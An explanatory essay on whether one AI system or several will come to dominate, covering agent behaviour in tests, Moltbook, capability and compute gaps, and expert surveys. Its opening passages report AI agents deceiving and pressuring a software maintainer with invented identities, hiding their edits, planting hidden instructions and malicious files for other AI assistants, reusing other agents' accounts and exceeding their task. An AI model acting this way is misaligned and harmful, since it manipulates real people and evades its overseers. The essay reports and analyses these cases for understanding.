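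In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to open-source software, to which anyone can propose changes. It researched the software's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve its change. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considers this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour on a real person without specific instructions to do so.

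Inventing several people differs from the long, fact-filled arguments that worked in the persuasion experiments. If several strangers make the same request, a maintainer may conclude that many users want the change, even if no one gives a good reason for it. The best defence is to judge the code and ignore how many people seem to support it. The institute says that in several cases the attempt failed only because people were vigilant.

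The agent also tried to influence people through their AI systems. It sent messages and files meant to get either the recipients or their AI coding assistants to run harmful code, and it planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them. Alder reached Marta in the same way, through the assistant that summarised her mail. The agent's attempts seem to have failed too, but they show that an agent can think of this method without a competitor to beat or an owner who suggests it.

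Some agents also cooperated. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed those instructions. An agent's influence can therefore outlast its run, even if the agent keeps no memory. Something similar happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems to regain control of those systems.

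As in the Hugging Face case, the agents were trying to finish a difficult task and had fewer safeguards than usual. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and had not told them to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But that mistake cannot be the whole explanation, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

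The institute does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought everything was part of the test. Although this uncertainty made no difference to the maintainer, it matters a great deal for predicting what such agents would do in ordinary use. The institute has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour there, and its investigation found no harm from the agents' actions.

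Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not competing here, although they come from competing companies. Each was trying to solve the challenge, and other people's AI systems were useful tools for doing so. The case is evidence that an agent may manipulate people to reach a goal it was given, even when that goal has nothing to do with influence. An agent with a rival could use the same tactics and would have another reason to use them.

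### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site with posts, comments and votes, like Reddit, but only AI agents can be members. The agents work for different people, and many also work elsewhere, for example as personal assistants or programmers. If agents with different owners were beginning to compete for influence over each other, Moltbook would be a natural place to look.

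Moltbook is large, but less busy than its membership suggests. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the site's front page, which claimed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Even if no agent had posted twice, more than a million would never have started a discussion.

Attention on Moltbook is extremely unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. The average post in the top 10% therefore got about 260 times as many upvotes as the average post below it. The study found this distribution much more unequal than those in human social and economic systems. A few successful posts could reach a very large number of agents, which would make the site attractive to anyone who wanted to influence those agents.

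The agents also seem to adapt to each other. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of each community and enforced those norms on others. If agents change what they write to win approval, whoever controls the votes can shape their behaviour without instructing them. However, the agents might only be imitating the human forums in their training data, without caring about approval. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) similarly asks whether the posting is really social or "largely an as-if performance".

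It is also unclear how much of the activity came from AI systems acting on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop. But agents join with an access key, and linking an agent to a human operator is optional. The operator may have told the agent what to post, or written the post and sent it with the agent's key. The security company Wiz reported that an exposed database had revealed millions of keys. Its report (cited in *Form Without Function*, 2026) calls Moltbook the AI social network "Any Human Can Control". *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the platform's novelty and speed raise questions about the validity of the data.

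A post in which an agent appears to praise its owner's product could therefore come from an agent competing for influence, an agent following orders, or a person posing as an agent. Researchers cannot tell which from the text alone or from counts of votes and replies. They would need to see the instructions each operator gave and a record of which posts the agent wrote without further help. Meta, which bought Moltbook in March 2026, could perhaps supply part of that record, but most of the instructions are on the operators' own computers.

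## How close together the leading systems are, and what experts expect

Several companies now have AI systems of similar ability, so rivals competing for influence could be evenly matched. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the gaps between models with its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

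### How the index works

The index puts models and tests on the same scale. In simplified form, each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and a model of ability C can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half marks. Epoch AI fits a curve of this kind to the real results on each test. It uses more than 50 tests, so it can compare models released years apart even if the newer one gets almost full marks on everything the older one took. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores about 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

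How much a gap matters depends on the test. Suppose one model scores 150 on the index and another scores 158, and both take a test of difficulty 150. If the test's steepness is 0.2, the weaker model gets 50% and the stronger one 83%. If it is 0.05, the stronger one gets only 60%.

The table shows the best scores of six companies in June 2026, with the range of uncertainty that Epoch AI gives for each.

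| Company | Model | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |

The count of 17 leaders exaggerates how often the lead passed from one company to another. o1-mini lost first place after 96 days to o1, another OpenAI model, so OpenAI led for 194 days before another company overtook it. An OpenAI model also had the highest published score for the whole year from June 2025, except for 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. But OpenAI's margins were often tiny. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day that scored 0.3 points apart, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The index counts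 any increase as a new lead, and its scores shift slightly whenever new results come in.

Positions can also change within months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 on a different index, compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. Until then Google had been ahead of Anthropic on this index, even though it was six points behind on the first one in June. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* then claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Developers choose which comparisons to publish, so a launch announcement is weak evidence about who is ahead overall.

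Public indexes can rank only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, only to approved customers, and a developer could use a stronger system for its own research without announcing it. The gap between two companies could therefore be much larger than the gap between their released models, or the company that appears to be behind could secretly be ahead.

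The index also measures general ability, which is not the same as influence. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, a small open model that chose the best of a dozen replies was as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. A company well behind on the index might therefore be as good as the leader at changing people's minds. It would probably still be worse at breaking into computers, which matters more for defeating rival systems early.

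### How far open models trail

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add many more potential competitors. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. In October 2025 it had estimated a gap of about three months.

More specialised tests mostly give longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a delay of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (published in September 2026) and six to seven months in cyber abilities (published in October). The UK's AI Security Institute found that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The general gap seems to have grown slightly while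 the cyber gap shrank, but the two organisations used different tests and periods, so these figures don't show a clear trend.

Individual systems can also lag by more than the average. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released seven months earlier.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of the general index, open models would be closer to eight months behind than four. One plausible reason is that developers can prepare their models for a test whose questions are public. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals, so private tests may exaggerate the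 gap.

Even an older model can be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and covered six releases. AISI regards the delay between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed systems, before everyone can get similar abilities without the same safeguards. The developer of an open model cannot take it back once people have downloaded it.

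This also makes a unipolar outcome harder to achieve by force. An attacker might be able to destroy every copy of a closed model by reaching only a few companies' data centres, but copies of an open model may be on thousands of private machines. The attacker might not need to find them all, though, because a stored copy can do little without many chips to run it.

### Who has the computing power

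A company's computing power limits how many copies of its systems can work at once and how many experiments its researchers can run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A million of Google's newer TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100s.

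| Developer | Central estimate, in millions of H100s | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI, maker of Grok | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

On the central estimates, OpenAI had about 28% of the five developers' total computing power. Any two of the others had more combined than OpenAI, except the pair of Meta and SpaceXAI. If only computing power mattered, no developer could have ignored a coalition formed to balance against it.

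The ranges are wide because developers rarely say which chips they have. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the estimates are based on electricity use, spending and press reports, and still involve some guesswork. They are least certain for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies use many of their chips for other purposes. They don't yet include Chinese developers.

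These shares can change quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. A rival whose computing power didn't grow for a year would fall far behind.

No developer uses most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's share was 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and that the five developers' combined share was probably less than half. Ownership is more concentrated. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

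OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes how Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, which is also one of its main competitors. In a serious conflict, Google could perhaps weaken Anthropic's AI systems by cutting off their chips, without any contest between the two companies' systems. This dependence gives data centre owners some of the leverage that Demeter had over the other gods. It also means that a world with five strong AI systems might have fewer than five independent centres of power.

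AI computing power is even more concentrated by country. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, less than any of the largest American cloud companies, and their share had been falling. Yet by June 2026 Alibaba's best model was only eight points behind OpenAI's. So a large advantage in chips had not produced an equally large advantage in released models, although it could matter more once companies run millions of agents at a time.

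Many businesses also build on the same few models. PYMNTS names Jump Trading, Balyasny and Box as users of Claude Fable 5.2. Jump Trading and Balyasny both trade in financial markets, so copies of the same Anthropic model may be working for competing traders. Counting firms could therefore overstate the number of independent competitors.

### Whether a leader is pulling away

Srinivasan infers from the many strong models that power will stay divided. The AI researcher Beren Millidge also leans towards expecting several systems to survive, but he notes that people who expect a single winner predict a close race too. A close race is therefore weak evidence for either view. Suppose someone considers the two outcomes equally likely, and thinks a close race at this stage has a 90% chance if several systems will survive and an 80% chance if one will win. Seeing a close race should then raise their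 probability of several survivors from 50% to only about 53%. We would learn more from seeing whether the leaders' advantage grows as their AI systems take over more of the research.

AI systems are doing more of that research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figures need outside confirmation. The company also found no sustained doubling of progress.

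These two findings are easy to reconcile. If Claude's 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Real gains could be smaller, because people have to check the results and experiments still need chips, or larger, if AI systems did useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. As AI's share grows, the speed of research depends more and more on the remaining human work. At a share of 90%, the same calculation makes research ten times as fast, so slow progress now does not rule out a sudden acceleration later.

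OpenAI also reports growing ability in this area. It judges that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety rules, according to the company's report on the model, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The April 2025 version of those rules defined High as roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A higher level, "Critical", covered fully automated AI research, or generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. Assistants for every researcher would be valuable, but they are still far from self-improvement that runs without people.

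OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first such model it has released outside the company. This wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached the threshold earlier. If one did, OpenAI would have benefited from it before anyone else.

Releasing a model reduces its developer's advantage, because competitors can use it too. They can pay to use it as a programming assistant, or train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation. If developers succeed in blocking this, or keep their best research systems to themselves, today's small gaps between the leading systems could widen even if nobody's methods improve faster than before.

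Long-run evidence about returns to research gives at best mixed support to the idea that a leading AI system would keep pulling further ahead. Millidge offers Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, as a possible case of exponential progress without exponentially growing effort. But he is unsure about the effort, and the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in 2020 that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips are therefore a better example of diminishing returns than of an exception to them. Progress stayed exponential because companies kept hiring more researchers. An AI system that could copy itself might keep expanding its research workforce in the same way, as long as it could get enough chips and electricity.

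Public scores so far show no company pulling far ahead of the others. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level in June 2026, although both were using AI heavily in their own research. This is modest evidence that using AI in research does not yet give one company a large, self-accelerating lead, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if a system could do all the research itself.

### What surveys of researchers show

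Few surveys ask experts directly whether one AI system or several will dominate. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett came close in *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (2021). In 2020 they contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss, and estimated how likely it was that each of several scenarios was the cause.

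In one of the survey's scenarios, a single hostile AI system quickly became capable of dominating the world. In another, developers accidentally trained multiple AI systems to seek influence, and people lost control when those systems failed catastrophically. The other scenarios included a gradual loss of influence to systems with badly chosen goals, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The respondents disagreed widely about which was most likely and had little confidence in their estimates. The survey therefore shows no expert consensus on a single winner, even among people who worked on these risks. It is also more than five years old and predates ChatGPT.

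Even if everyone had agreed, we could not infer the probability of a unipolar outcome from its answers. Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance that a single system dominates, which would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance that several systems survive, which would carry a 2% risk. The first outcome contributes 3 percentage points of risk and the second contributes 1.4. This expert would attribute about two-thirds of the risk to a single system while still expecting several to survive.

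For a much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 79% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the manipulation of large-scale public opinion. The survey didn't cover the number of systems, and this question didn't distinguish between one system manipulating everyone and many systems pulling people in different directions.

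Respondents also considered the argument that, once AI systems did nearly all research, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A majority gave this argument at least about an even chance of being right. But faster progress worldwide could happen whether one developer pulls ahead or the leaders stay close, since several developers could accelerate together.

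Individual writers have published opinions on the number of systems, but they are not a sample of experts. People who write about a single all-powerful AI often do so because they fear one, and investors in many AI companies have reasons to expect many winners. Millidge thinks any confident prediction is foolhardy.

A more useful survey would ask experts to estimate the chance that, by a fixed date, one AI system or its owner could defeat all the others combined. They could answer without first imagining a catastrophe. Their forecasts would be harder to check, though, because a system that could defeat the rest might, like Homer's Zeus, never have to do so.
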